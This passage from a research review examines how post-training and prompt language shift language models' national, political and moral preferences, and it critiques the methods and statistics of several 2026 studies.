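| Qwen 2.5 | +0.13 | −0.99 | +3.06 | +1.94 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.32 | −0.47 | +0.42 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 | +0.22 | +0.88 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| GLM 4 | +0.81 | +0.25 | +1.36 | +0.80 |

The average absolute gap was about 0.32 in the base models and 0.93 in the chat models, or 0.28 and 0.65 without Mistral. These averages are also calculated from the paper's figures, and Bladon and Bent do not report them. The gap widened in every pair except GLM, whereas flattening would have narrowed it.

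The evidence for widening is suggestive at best. A paired t-test on the sizes of the seven gaps gives p of about 0.09. Noisier scores also raise the average size of the gaps, even if the true gaps stay the same, and the chat models' scores can vary more between scenarios. Qwen's 95% confidence interval in English, for example, was ±0.19 for the base model and ±0.85 for the chat model.

Bladon and Bent also tested whether Chinese prompts push chat models toward China more than they push base models. On average they did, but only by 0.20, which could easily be chance (p = 0.66). All seven base models favoured China slightly more in Chinese than in English. After post-training, most of these gaps were larger, but those of Qwen and Baichuan had become negative, which offset the positive ones and kept the average change small.

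Post-training affected English and Chinese answers differently, as the last two columns of the table show. In the three Western-made models, the English answers moved against China while the Chinese answers hardly moved. Qwen's answers moved toward China in both languages, but further in English. For both Baichuan and Yi, the English and Chinese answers moved in opposite directions. In the manifesto experiment by Weeber and colleagues, by contrast, English training shifted answers in five Western languages together. The results may differ because Chinese is more distant from English, because the subject is different, or because the developers wrote separate post-training data in Chinese.

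A general increase in confidence can't explain the whole pattern, because two of the gaps reversed. If post-training had multiplied all of a model's scores by the same factor, its gap would have grown but kept its direction.

Bladon and Bent attribute Qwen's negative gap to saturation, meaning that its English score was already too high for Chinese to raise further. But log-odds have no ceiling, and saturation would explain a gap of zero better than a fall of 0.99. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports gaps in the same direction on the sovereignty of Taiwan, where a low score means agreement with Beijing. DeepSeek's chat model got 5 of 10 questions right in Chinese and 1 of 10 in English, and Qwen 2.5 72B got 3 and 2. The study suggests that the developers deliberately aimed the Chinese government's position at foreign readers, but ten questions are too few to show a motive,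 and Qwen's scores differ by only one answer.

### French prompts and mixed prompts

French had its strongest effect on Mistral, whose chat model's score on favouring France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, a change of 1.91 (p < 0.0001). The study included only one French-made model, so this result can't establish that models generally favour their maker's country more when prompted in its language. The paper calls Mistral's score the only positive one for France after post-training, but its table gives positive scores in French for five other chat models, including Gemma, whose +0.57 is higher than Mistral's score.

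Prompting in French also made all four Chinese-made chat models favour China less. Qwen's score fell by 2.02 to about 0.89, so it favoured China most in English, less in Chinese and least in French.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Bladon and Bent combined scenarios in one language with questions in the other:

| Scenario language | Question language | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
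| English | English | −3.02 | +3.09 |
| English | Chinese | −1.09 | +2.40 |
| Chinese | English | −0.03 | +2.52 |
| Chinese | Chinese | −0.07 | +1.86 |

Changing only the question to Chinese moved Mistral's score by 1.93, about two thirds of the full difference, and in Qwen the language of the question mattered slightly more than that of the scenario. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the effect comes from the language of the scenario and not from that of the question.

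### The share of probability on valid answers

A score based on the probabilities of A and B means little if the model is likely to write something else. Bladon and Bent therefore added the two probabilities together. The sum was at least 0.99 for the six base models other than Mistral. For Mistral's base model it was 0.0004, and for its chat model it was 0.09 in English but about 0.6 in French and Chinese. Mistral's large gaps between languages are therefore differences between English scores based on a small fraction of the likely replies and French and Chinese scores based on more than half. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found a similar problem when it asked models to pick a number. In one setup, an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B gave valid answers a total probability below 0.0001.

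Two other chat models, GLM and Yi, appeared to refuse to answer only because they had learned to start their replies differently. GLM nearly always began with a line break, and Yi often began with an opening bracket. When the researchers added that character to the prompt, the two letters received between 91% and 100% of the probability. Without this correction, Yi would have appeared to move toward China, like the other Chinese-made models.

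Llama's chat model assigned a total probability of only 0.55 to the two letters in English. The chat models of Gemma, Qwen and Baichuan assigned them at least 0.97 without correction.

GLM's base model gave valid answers, but its preferences among the eight countries had a spread of 19.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 to 8.9 in the other six. Post-training reduced this spread to 3.8 instead of increasing it. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's developers included examples of instructions and answers in pretraining. If so, GLM's pair, the only one in which the language gap narrowed, may not be a true comparison of before and after post-training. Without GLM and Mistral, the average gap rises from 0.17 to 0.73.

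### Translation, invented countries and written answers

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, translated the scenarios. The Chinese versions imitate the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and the French versions that of Agence France-Presse. A model may favour China more in response to text that resembles Xinhua than in response to ordinary Chinese. Each base model received the same scenarios as its chat version, so style alone would not widen the gap unless post-training made models more sensitive to it.

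The chat models received an extra sentence acknowledging that both sides had valid perspectives, which made them less likely to refuse. In tests with Qwen and Mistral, removing the sentence or adding it to the base prompts changed the results by only about 0.3. Rewording the question did not reverse either model's preference. When told to answer as neutrally as possible, Qwen's chat model still favoured China, though its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from 3.09 to 1.37.

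Bladon and Bent then replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen's chat model gave its highest score to "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese (+0.88), and its lowest to "Bretherland", which sounds English (−1.03). Mistral had the opposite preference. The models therefore weren't relying only on facts about China's past conduct. But the effect was much smaller than with real names, so associations with the actual countries probably matter too.

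In the last and least reassuring check, each chat model answered 60 times, writing one or two sentences of reasoning before each answer. The "choice" column below averages the answers, counting +1 for each that favoured China and −1 for each that favoured the other country. The next column gives the log-odds of the final letter after the model's own reasoning.

| Chat model | Choice | Log-odds after reasoning | Log-odds without reasoning |
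|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −0.50 | −3.27 | −2.77 |
| Llama 3 | 0.00 | −0.52 | −0.96 |
| Gemma 4 | −0.42 | −4.65 | −1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.03 | +0.84 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.12 | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| GLM 4 | −0.05 | −2.47 | −0.10 |

The log-odds have the same sign with and without reasoning in six of the seven models, which Bladon and Bent take as confirmation. But Qwen's written answers favoured China only about half the time. It tended to choose option B and justify whichever country was listed there. Bladon and Bent correctly point out that Qwen's preference still appears in the log-odds, but users read the answer, not the log-odds. Only Mistral and Gemma clearly favoured one side in their written answers.

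Reasoning also moved GLM's log-odds by 2.37 and Gemma's by 3.64, more than almost any language gap in the study. According to work cited in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), mismatches between the first token and the written answer grow as models get worse at following instructions, so they could distort a comparison between base and chat models. The written test's results are not broken down by language, so the wider gaps between Chinese and English may not appear in ordinary replies.

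### Whether post-training created the preferences or revealed them

The paper's title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, attributes national preferences to post-training, but its discussion accepts that post-training may instead have made existing preferences measurable. These explanations are difficult to separate because a valid answer may not be meaningful. Liu and colleagues gave survey questions to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. All three chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so Liu and colleagues did not interpret the answers as values. A model like that would score close to zero in Bladon and Bent's test, which averages over both orders of the options.

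Reversing the order is still worthwhile. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 base and post-trained models on questions with known answers. They found that combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the cases in which reordering changed the answer, though some of the answers that became stable were wrong.

Bladon and Bent argue that their test works for Qwen because it detected a strong preference in the chat model. This shows that the test works on the chat model, but not on the base model. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They counted how often models that had chosen the right letter switched to a wrong one after a misleading hint. The Qwen2.5 7B base model did so 5,580 times, more often than its chat version. Because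 it had first chosen the right letter in each of these cases, it can evidently connect letters with what the options say, which makes its neutral score on China more believable.

But the same study gives a reason to doubt that this base model is free of assistant training. Qwen's developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be why it behaved so differently from the other four base models they tested, though they could not check.

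A base model can also be neutral on average because it takes different sides in different contexts. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished English sentences to Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version. The base model continued a sentence about abortion access with an argument for abortion rights, and one about public health insurance with an attack on it. The chat model usually described several points of view. Tam also measured the models' internal states along a line that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress, and found a range of 1.75 for the base model and 0.40 for the chat model. The comparison is rough because Tam derived the line from the chat model, but it suggests that post-training can narrow the expression of political differences that pretraining left in a model.

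Bladon and Bent seem to have found the reverse, since their chat models had stronger preferences than the base models. The test format may explain much of the difference. Tam points out that a chat model can present both sides when it writes freely, but not when it has to choose between two letters. A base model that argues for China in some contexts and against it in others would score near zero in a two-letter test. Post-training could then produce a strong score by making one of these positions the default, without teaching the model anything new about China.

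Pretraining data can affect such preferences. Waight and colleagues made a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government by adding state news to its pretraining, so "not the data" is too strong as a general claim. Bladon and Bent do show that the chat models' preferences, as measured by A and B, differ greatly from those of their base models.

Researchers could ask the base models factual questions about the same countries in the same format, such as which of two has more people. If a base model answered correctly in both orders and all three languages, a neutral score on the disputes would more likely reflect neutrality. Bladon and Bent recommend testing a model like OLMo after each stage of its training.

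In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences in arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, hold in everyday scenarios. They asked OLMo 3 7B each of 4,442 questions 30 times directly and in 30 such scenarios. They called a preference deep if the model's favourite answer usually stayed the same in the scenarios, and shallow if it did not.

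| Training stage | Questions with a deep preference | Questions with a shallow preference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

The share of deep preferences hardly changed, while shallow ones multiplied. The method could help here, although choosing a butterfly is very different from judging a military dispute. If Qwen's preference for China were shallow, it should weaken in new contexts, and the written answers suggest that it might. If the gaps between languages were shallow too, post-training would have widened them in one particular test without giving the model different views in each language.

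### Values in a larger Qwen base model

A comparison of the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 32B provides some evidence that a base model can express values when it writes freely. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) added this exploratory comparison to a study of ten chat models, *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They wrote 36 scenarios in which two of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values conflict. In one, an upstream country plans a project that would give it control over a region's water but damage the environment downstream, which sets power against universalism (concern for all people and nature). The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each reply reflected a value and whether the reply defended or criticized that value.

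Both the base and chat models adapted to assigned roles, reflecting a value most when speaking as a supporter of it and least when speaking as an opponent. The models could therefore represent different values before post-training, but this doesn't show that they preferred any of them.

The researchers also asked the models to assess the claim that a given value can cause harm. On a scale from −2 (strong criticism) to +2 (strong defence), the base model scored +0.15 on universalism and −0.67 on power, while the chat model scored +0.58 and −1.35. Post-training more than doubled the base model's gap between the two values, which is more consistent with strengthening existing preferences than with creating new ones.

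A third test told the models that disaster was imminent and made them choose between two options. In the base model, the priority of power rose by 2.97 and that of universalism fell by 1.87. In the chat model, both rose, by 0.77 and 0.07 respectively. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a substantial recalibration by instruction tuning. But in their list of scenarios, power, stimulation and hedonism always come first in their pairs, which the prompt labels option A, and universalism and conformity always come second. In the base model, the first three values rose and the other two fell, as would happen if it tended to choose option A, like the base models in Liu and colleagues' study. Unless Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options, this result may be weak evidence about values.

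The replies to the claims about harm are better evidence because the prompts offered no lettered options. But the comparison covers only one model family and doesn't compare languages, and the researchers checked GPT-4o's scoring against human judgments only for chat models. The comparison still shows why a neutral score on a test with two lettered options is weak evidence that a base model has no leaning. A test of differences between languages could use the same approach, with base and chat models writing about the same conflict in English and Chinese.

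## Differences between languages in finished models

Most multilingual studies of values test only finished assistants. Their results show which gaps between languages remain, but not which stage of training caused them. Bladon and Bent could compare gaps in three languages before and after post-training only because the base models were public. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini have not released their base models.

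### Placing a neutral text between two sides

In the broadest political test, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages instead of answering survey questions, which produced about 74,000 passages. On each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. One English prompt was "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." A neutral prompt replaced "supporting" with a word such as "regarding".

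The researchers used embedding models, which turn a text into numbers that represent its meaning. They trained a simple classifier to separate the ten passages for the position from the ten against it, then applied it to the ten neutral passages. Each neutral passage scores 2p − 1, where p is the classifier's probability that the passage belongs to the "for" side. A probability of 0.70 gives a score of 0.40, which leans toward "for", and a probability of 0.50 gives 0. The average over the ten neutral passages is the model's "neutral point" for that language and topic. They also rescaled the scores so that one unit is about one standard deviation among passages.

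Each classifier learns from one model writing in one language, so it never compares Thai text with English text. But this makes the neutral point depend on the one-sided passages as well as the neutral ones. If a model argues against immigration more mildly in Thai than in English, its Thai "against" passages will be more like neutral text, and the Thai neutral point will shift toward "against" even if the neutral passages have the same content in both languages. This could well have happened, because the models hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it.

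### Language, topic and model

The table divides the variation in the scores of the neutral passages by source.

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Differences among the ten passages in each combination | 88.0% |
| Language, including effects specific to a topic | 7.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Model, including effects specific to a language or topic | 1.4% |

Amayuelas and colleagues emphasize the last three rows, where language accounts for 62% of the variation and the model for 12%, but the first row is far larger. The ten passages came from ten different prompts, and the differences among them hardly shrank at temperature 0, so they come mostly from the wording of the request. Rephrasing a question in English may therefore change the answer more than asking the same question in Turkish.

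The effect of language depended almost entirely on the topic. On democracy, the Arabic neutral point was 0.71 above the average for all languages, and the Japanese one was 0.96 below it. On immigration, the English neutral point was 0.45 below average, while the German and French ones were more than 0.4 above it. By contrast, Weeber and colleagues found few gaps among five Western languages, but the two studies measured different things. A model could agree with the same statements about immigration in English and German and still write articles on the topic that slant differently in each language.

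Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that no language is uniformly more conservative than another. Their analysis can't establish this, because they did not sort the two sides of each topic into left and right. A language that consistently leans left might score high on environmental policies and low on defence operations, which would look like an effect that varies by topic in their analysis.

### Whether the shifts follow culture

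If the neutral points reflected the values of each language's speakers, they should correlate with survey answers. The researchers found suitable World Values Survey questions for 11 of the 14 topics, averaged the answers by country, and combined the country averages for each language, weighted by each country's number of native speakers. None of the 11 correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 16 languages, even an uncorrected correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

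They also checked whether languages from the same cultural bloc had similar neutral points, using the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations. The most similar pairs were Spanish and Russian, German and Portuguese, Hindi and Swahili, and Greek and Chinese, and each pair spans two of his civilizations. Agreement between the language clusters and the blocs was 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It never exceeded 0.26 across 330 other reasonable ways of doing the analysis.

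Other details make culture a doubtful explanation. Language mattered about as much for technical topics as for those the researchers had classed as value-laden. One of the widest gaps was on public transport, where the Chinese neutral point was 1.2 higher than the Portuguese one. The Chinese point was higher in all 11 models, and it is hard to see what difference in values would cause this.

Translation is another plausible explanation for the differences between languages. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases that make up the prompts once for each language, and all 11 models received the same translations, so a misleading Chinese phrase would shift every model in the same direction. Such errors could contribute to the 0.61 correlation between the average pattern of ten models and the pattern of the eleventh. Some of the positions were also strange to oppose, such as "medical services"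 or "urban mobility", and models may have interpreted these requests differently in different languages.

The researchers estimated how much translation could affect the results by comparing synonyms. Replacing "regarding" with a similar word moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. They argue that translation could explain the language effect only if it mattered much more than the choice between synonyms. But it might well matter more, because a new translation would also change the wording of the topic, the position and the rest of the sentence. The study did not include a second, independent translation, which would settle the question.

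Human readers' ratings partly supported the scores. Within each of four languages, topics' average scores correlated with the readers' ratings at 0.51 to 0.77. However, the readers rarely thought that a neutral passage opposed the position. The check also tested only the order of topics within a language, not the differences between languages.

The study's figure of 14.5% uneven pairs measures whether a model helps both sides equally within one language, not how its answers differ between languages. It comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which compared 12,318 pairs of passages for and against a position. In almost all the uneven pairs, the model had given more help to the side in favour. The problem was worst for gender, immigration and climate change, where between 25% and 40% of pairs were uneven. The figure depends on the judge. On a shared sample of 2,419 pairs, Gemini rated 14.1% uneven and GPT-5.4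 mini only 2.8%, although their ratings matched on the direction and the worst topics.

Post-training probably explains part of this imbalance. Models learn to refuse requests in post-training, and these models refused to argue against a position almost three times as often as for it. But even the four models that almost never refused were less even-handed on the three worst topics, so refusals can't fully explain the imbalance.

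### Switching the language or naming a country

Survey audits allow a more direct comparison with people. Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming a country moved models' answers further than changing the language did, and they also measured whether the answers moved closer to those of people. Some prompts asked the model to answer as a person from a country, some asked it to predict such a person's answer, and some only mentioned that the user was from there. All of these prompts were also in the local language. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to those of people in the country, compared with asking in English without naming a country.

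| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Answer as a person from there | Predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

The starting distance was between 0.31 and 0.37, so even the largest improvements removed only about a fifth of it. Part of the distance was unavoidable because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the full range of answers from a population. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, so its results are less complete.

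The models were most accurate at predicting answers about religion, gender roles and work, and least accurate on trust in institutions and democracy. This suggests that they learned which countries are more religious but don't use that information merely because a question is in Arabic or Hindi. Their answers to a plain question in Arabic are therefore not a good measure of what they learned about Arab countries.

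Rigouts Terryn and Bulté separated the effects of prompt language and named culture more fully in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which covers 63 survey items in 11 languages. Naming a culture in an English prompt aligned answers with that culture's values as well as naming it in the culture's own language. Whatever the prompt, the answers of all ten models remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance, and they varied little with the developer's country.

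Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about developers in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating site Kialo, then scored the answers on Hofstede's dimensions. The models' values resembled those of people in their developers' countries and stayed consistent when the researchers switched between English and Chinese.

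Their main comparison exaggerates the contrast because it includes only statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers. It also tests the American models in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, so the developer's country and the prompt language change together. The finding that values persisted when the prompt language changed comes from a separate comparison that doesn't have this problem. As in the two surveys, changing the language alone did little to make a model's answers more local.

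### Language skill and cultural fit

Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models that speak a language better also represent its speakers better. They used three Gemma models and three older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and write down the replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share among real survey respondents.

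Gemma models with better language skills matched people's values more closely in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was clearly true only in English. In Danish and Portuguese the relationship was not significant, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched people's values less closely. These trends rest on three models per developer, so one unusual model could change them.

The consistency of a model's answers predicted its match with human values better than its language skill did. This may be partly mathematical, because random variation lowers any correlation. The highest expected correlation between two noisy measures is roughly the square root of the product of their consistencies. If a model's repeated answers correlate at 0.30 and resampled human answers at 0.75, the limit is √(0.30 × 0.75), or about 0.47, even if the model's underlying values are identical to people's.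 The best match in the study was around 0.4. Unstable answers may therefore have made some models' values seem further from people's than they were.

The study also compared how well each model's answers matched American and local values. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. If English post-training shifted all languages equally toward American values, the Portuguese answers should have been closer to American values too. But the models' answers were noisy and the countries' values are similar, so this is weak evidence against an equal shift.

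### The language of the dilemma and of the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and not always in the language of the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. The study used 847 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Models read each dilemma in English or Chinese, reasoned in either language, and decided whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Of the thirteen models tested, nine completed all four combinations, two did not reason in Chinese, and two did not produce separate reasoning.

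Suppose a model condemns the narrator at these made-up rates:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 45% | 37% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 42% | 35% |

Changing the reasoning language moves the rate by an average of 7.5 points (8 in the first row and 7 in the second), while changing the language of the dilemma moves it by an average of 2.5 (3 in the first column and 2 in the second). A standard test would compare only 45% with 35%, which would not show which change was responsible.

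Changing the reasoning language shifted the rate of harsh verdicts by an average of 7.2 points for the Reddit dilemmas and 6.9 for the Chinese dilemmas. Changing the language of the dilemma shifted it by 3.5 and 3.3 points. The abstract describes this as twice the variance, but the figures are average shifts. The shifts also varied widely between models. The reasoning language moved Ernie's rate by more than 20 points, while neither language moved Claude's by as much as 3.

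The pattern was different for individual verdicts. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the language of the dilemma flipped more verdicts than changing the reasoning language in seven of the nine models. On the Reddit dilemmas, the two changes flipped roughly equal numbers. The overall rate doesn't reflect all of these flips because those in opposite directions cancel out. If changing the dilemma's language makes 10 verdicts out of 100 more lenient and 8 harsher, 18 verdicts flip but the rate moves by only 2 points. If changing the reasoning language makes 13 more lenient and 5 harsher, 18 also flip, but the rate moves by 8 points. The reasoning language therefore had more effect on a model's overall severity, with reasoning in Chinese mostly making it more lenient, but the dilemma's language could matter just as much to someone asking about a single dilemma.

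Li and colleagues argue that the models became more lenient in Chinese without changing their moral priorities. They had five AI models score each dilemma on concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, then fitted the equation

log-odds of a harsh verdict = b₀ + b₁ × care + b₂ × loyalty + …

with one term for each concern. The constant b₀ measures general severity, and the other coefficients measure how much each concern affects the verdict. Across the language conditions, b₀ changed while the ranking of the other coefficients stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.88. The equation predicts verdicts only moderately well, however, so it could miss changes in how a model weighs a particular case. Li and colleagues themselves describe individual dilemmas in which a model appealed to different moral principles in the two languages.

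Their method may also change more than the reasoning language. One of their instructions told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, which is close to assigning it a persona. When they told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The reasoning was also about four times shorter in Chinese, and shorter reasoning tended to come with lenient verdicts. Some Chinese-made models rarely or never followed instructions to reason in English about a Chinese dilemma. Among models that mostly complied, the reasoning language still had the larger effect on the Chinese dilemmas, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

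The result suggests a way for post-training to even out differences between languages without removing any values. Some models in the experiment by Dobler and colleagues were trained to reason in English about questions in other languages. Such a model might give Chinese users the verdicts it reaches in English, while still being more lenient whenever it reasons in Chinese.

### Morals drawn from stories

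The tests described so far present a fixed question or position. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) gave people and models more freedom by asking for the moral of a story. They machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, for a total of 588 morals by 588 people. Seven models did the same task, instructed to respond as a native speaker from the relevant country.

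The researchers used embedding models to measure how similar the morals were in meaning. Five of the seven models wrote morals that were more alike across languages than people's were. The other two were small models, and Wu and Piper attribute their greater variety to poor answers. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Readers generally preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, despite their uniformity.

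This comparison mixes differences between languages with differences between individuals, so the apparent flattening may not be a loss of language differences. Human morals in different languages come from different people, whereas a model's all come from the same model. Two morals by people who shared a language were only 0.011 more similar (p = 0.054) than two by people who did not, compared with an average similarity of 0.42 between languages. Almost all of the human variation was therefore between individuals.

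A fairer test of language differences would measure how much less similar a model's answers are across languages than when it answers repeatedly in the same language. If similarity fell by 0.011, the model would have the same language effect as people while still producing far less varied morals. The study is good evidence that models offer a narrow range of interpretations, but weak evidence that they differ less between languages than people do.

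### The same judgment with a different yes

Some apparent gaps arise because yes and no work differently across languages. When asked "Do you not agree?", a Japanese speaker who does not agree can answer "hai", usually translated as "yes", to confirm the negative statement. An English speaker who does not agree might say "no". A researcher who counted every "yes" as agreement would wrongly record the two speakers as having different opinions.

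*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight recent models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The models answered questions about up to 105 short moral stories. Some questions were plain, such as whether someone's act was wrong, and others were negative, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The researchers scored each reply by its opening word, and another AI model judged what the full sentence meant. The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. When stronger judges reviewed a sample of those conflicts, they agreed with the full-sentence reading at least 93% of the time.

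After questions like "Wasn't it wrong?", 97% of English replies used "yes" to mean that the act was wrong or "no" to mean that it was not, but only 21% of the corresponding Chinese replies did. If a model judged an act wrong every time in both languages, and these shares applied to that act, it would begin with "yes" 97% of the time in English and 21% in Chinese. Counting opening words would then show a moral gap of 76 points, even though the model's judgments were the same. The English share also depended on the wording of the question. It was 99% for "Don't you think" questions but only 22% for questions beginning "Do you not agree" or "Do you not oppose".

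Plain questions have a smaller version of this problem, because the models tended to answer "no". They condemned an act about 22 percentage points less often when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right. This tendency varied with the combination of model and language, so a study that always asked whether acts were wrong could find false gaps between languages. Huang and colleagues recommend scoring the whole sentence, or offering full statements as options and balancing their order and the wording of the question.

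When they scored answers in this second way, a model's judgments of the same story in two languages differed by 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while two models' judgments in the same language differed by 0.15. In *Clash of Languages*, by contrast, language mattered more than the choice of model. The stories and political topics are too different for either study to refute the other. But Weeber and colleagues also found more differences between models than between languages, which is another reason to suspect that the method or the translations in *Clash of Languages* enlarged the effect of language.

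### Cultural gaps and other gaps

Weak language skill can also look like a difference in values. Part of *One Model, Many Morals* compares 13 open models with moral judgments that other researchers had collected separately from speakers of six languages. On weighted F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If they had expressed local values in each language, they should have scored about equally well in all six. A model that always chose the same answer would score 0.33 if the correct answers were evenly split between two options, so the Hindi answers may be poor evidence of the models' moral values.

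*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar connection in an earlier test with Hofstede's questionnaire. Models expressed consistent values when the researchers varied the prompt within one language, but noticeably different values when the language changed. These differences were correlated with differences in how well the models generated text.

A gap that remains after post-training may still be cultural, but researchers have to distinguish it from gaps with other causes:

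| Possible cause of a gap | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Values in the language's text | The gap persists across translations and answer formats, and matches opinions in that text |
| Translation | The gap changes with a second, independent translation |
| Weak language skill | The model also makes more mistakes on factual questions in that language |
| Answer format | The gap shrinks when researchers score full sentences instead of letters or opening words |

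The first row refers to opinions in the pretraining text, which can differ from speakers' own opinions, as when the text comes from state media. A gap between languages may therefore still come from pretraining even if it matches the WVS poorly.

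## Training models toward particular cultures

Several recent experiments have trained models to express the values of particular countries, and the models' answers usually moved closer to those of the target populations. But in the experiments that measured variation between countries, the models' answers varied far less than people's do. Most of the experiments started from finished assistants and used English prompts, so they test whether further training can add differences, but can't show whether it would preserve those a base model already has.

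### Survey answers from 14 countries

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six assistants with 4 to 9 billion parameters on WVS answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China, Uruguay and the United States. For each country, they trained the models on 20 people's answers to 31 questions, then tested them on the same questions with 80 people. Each prompt was in English and described a respondent's country, region, age, sex, class, education and marital status.

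Both of the study's measures depend on how similar two answers are. If a question's options have an order, the similarity is

1 − (distance between the answers) / (number of options − 1)

On a four-point scale, answers of 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the options have no order, the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between a respondent's answer and the model's answer for that person. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for two people from different countries. The researchers multiply both scores by 100.

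Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 2) and 11.9 points (Mistral). But diversity, which is 37.9 among real respondents, fell sharply:

| Model | Diversity before | After training on all 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
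| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

To test the influence of mainstream cultures, the researchers left the United States and Australia out of one version. This did not restore diversity, which fell even further in four of the six models. American and Australian answers therefore don't seem to have caused the flattening.

The diversity score combines differences between countries with differences between individuals, who often disagree even within one country. As with Ziaei's survey-trained models, a model can raise its accuracy by leaving out variation it can't predict. If a model drew each answer at random from the true distribution for that country, its diversity would match the human score of 37.9, but its alignment would probably be only a little above 62, the average similarity between people from different countries.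 Mistral reached an alignment of 69.9 with a diversity of 5.0. A nearly uniform model therefore scores higher on alignment than one that reproduces every country's distribution of answers perfectly.

After training on all 14 countries, Gemma 2 gave almost everyone the same answer to each question, using an average of 1.07 different options. But only 47.6% of its answers were the most common human answer, and in the other models the share was 52% to 58%. These results only partly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the fine-tuned models converged on majority opinion. For example, 53.8% of people said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". The researchers suggest that this answer is a cautious middle option close to most people's answers. But the majority answer would have scored about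 5 points higher on their similarity measure.

They also warn that fine-tuning can harm minorities, citing the group of Nigerians whose answers the models matched least well. Qwen2.5's alignment with this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. But after training on all 14 countries, alignment with the group rose in three models and fell in three, one of them by only 0.2 points. It fell in all six only when the training data left out the United States and Australia. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning generally harms minorities, especially since the researchers chose the group for its low scores.

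### Active neurons before and after fine-tuning

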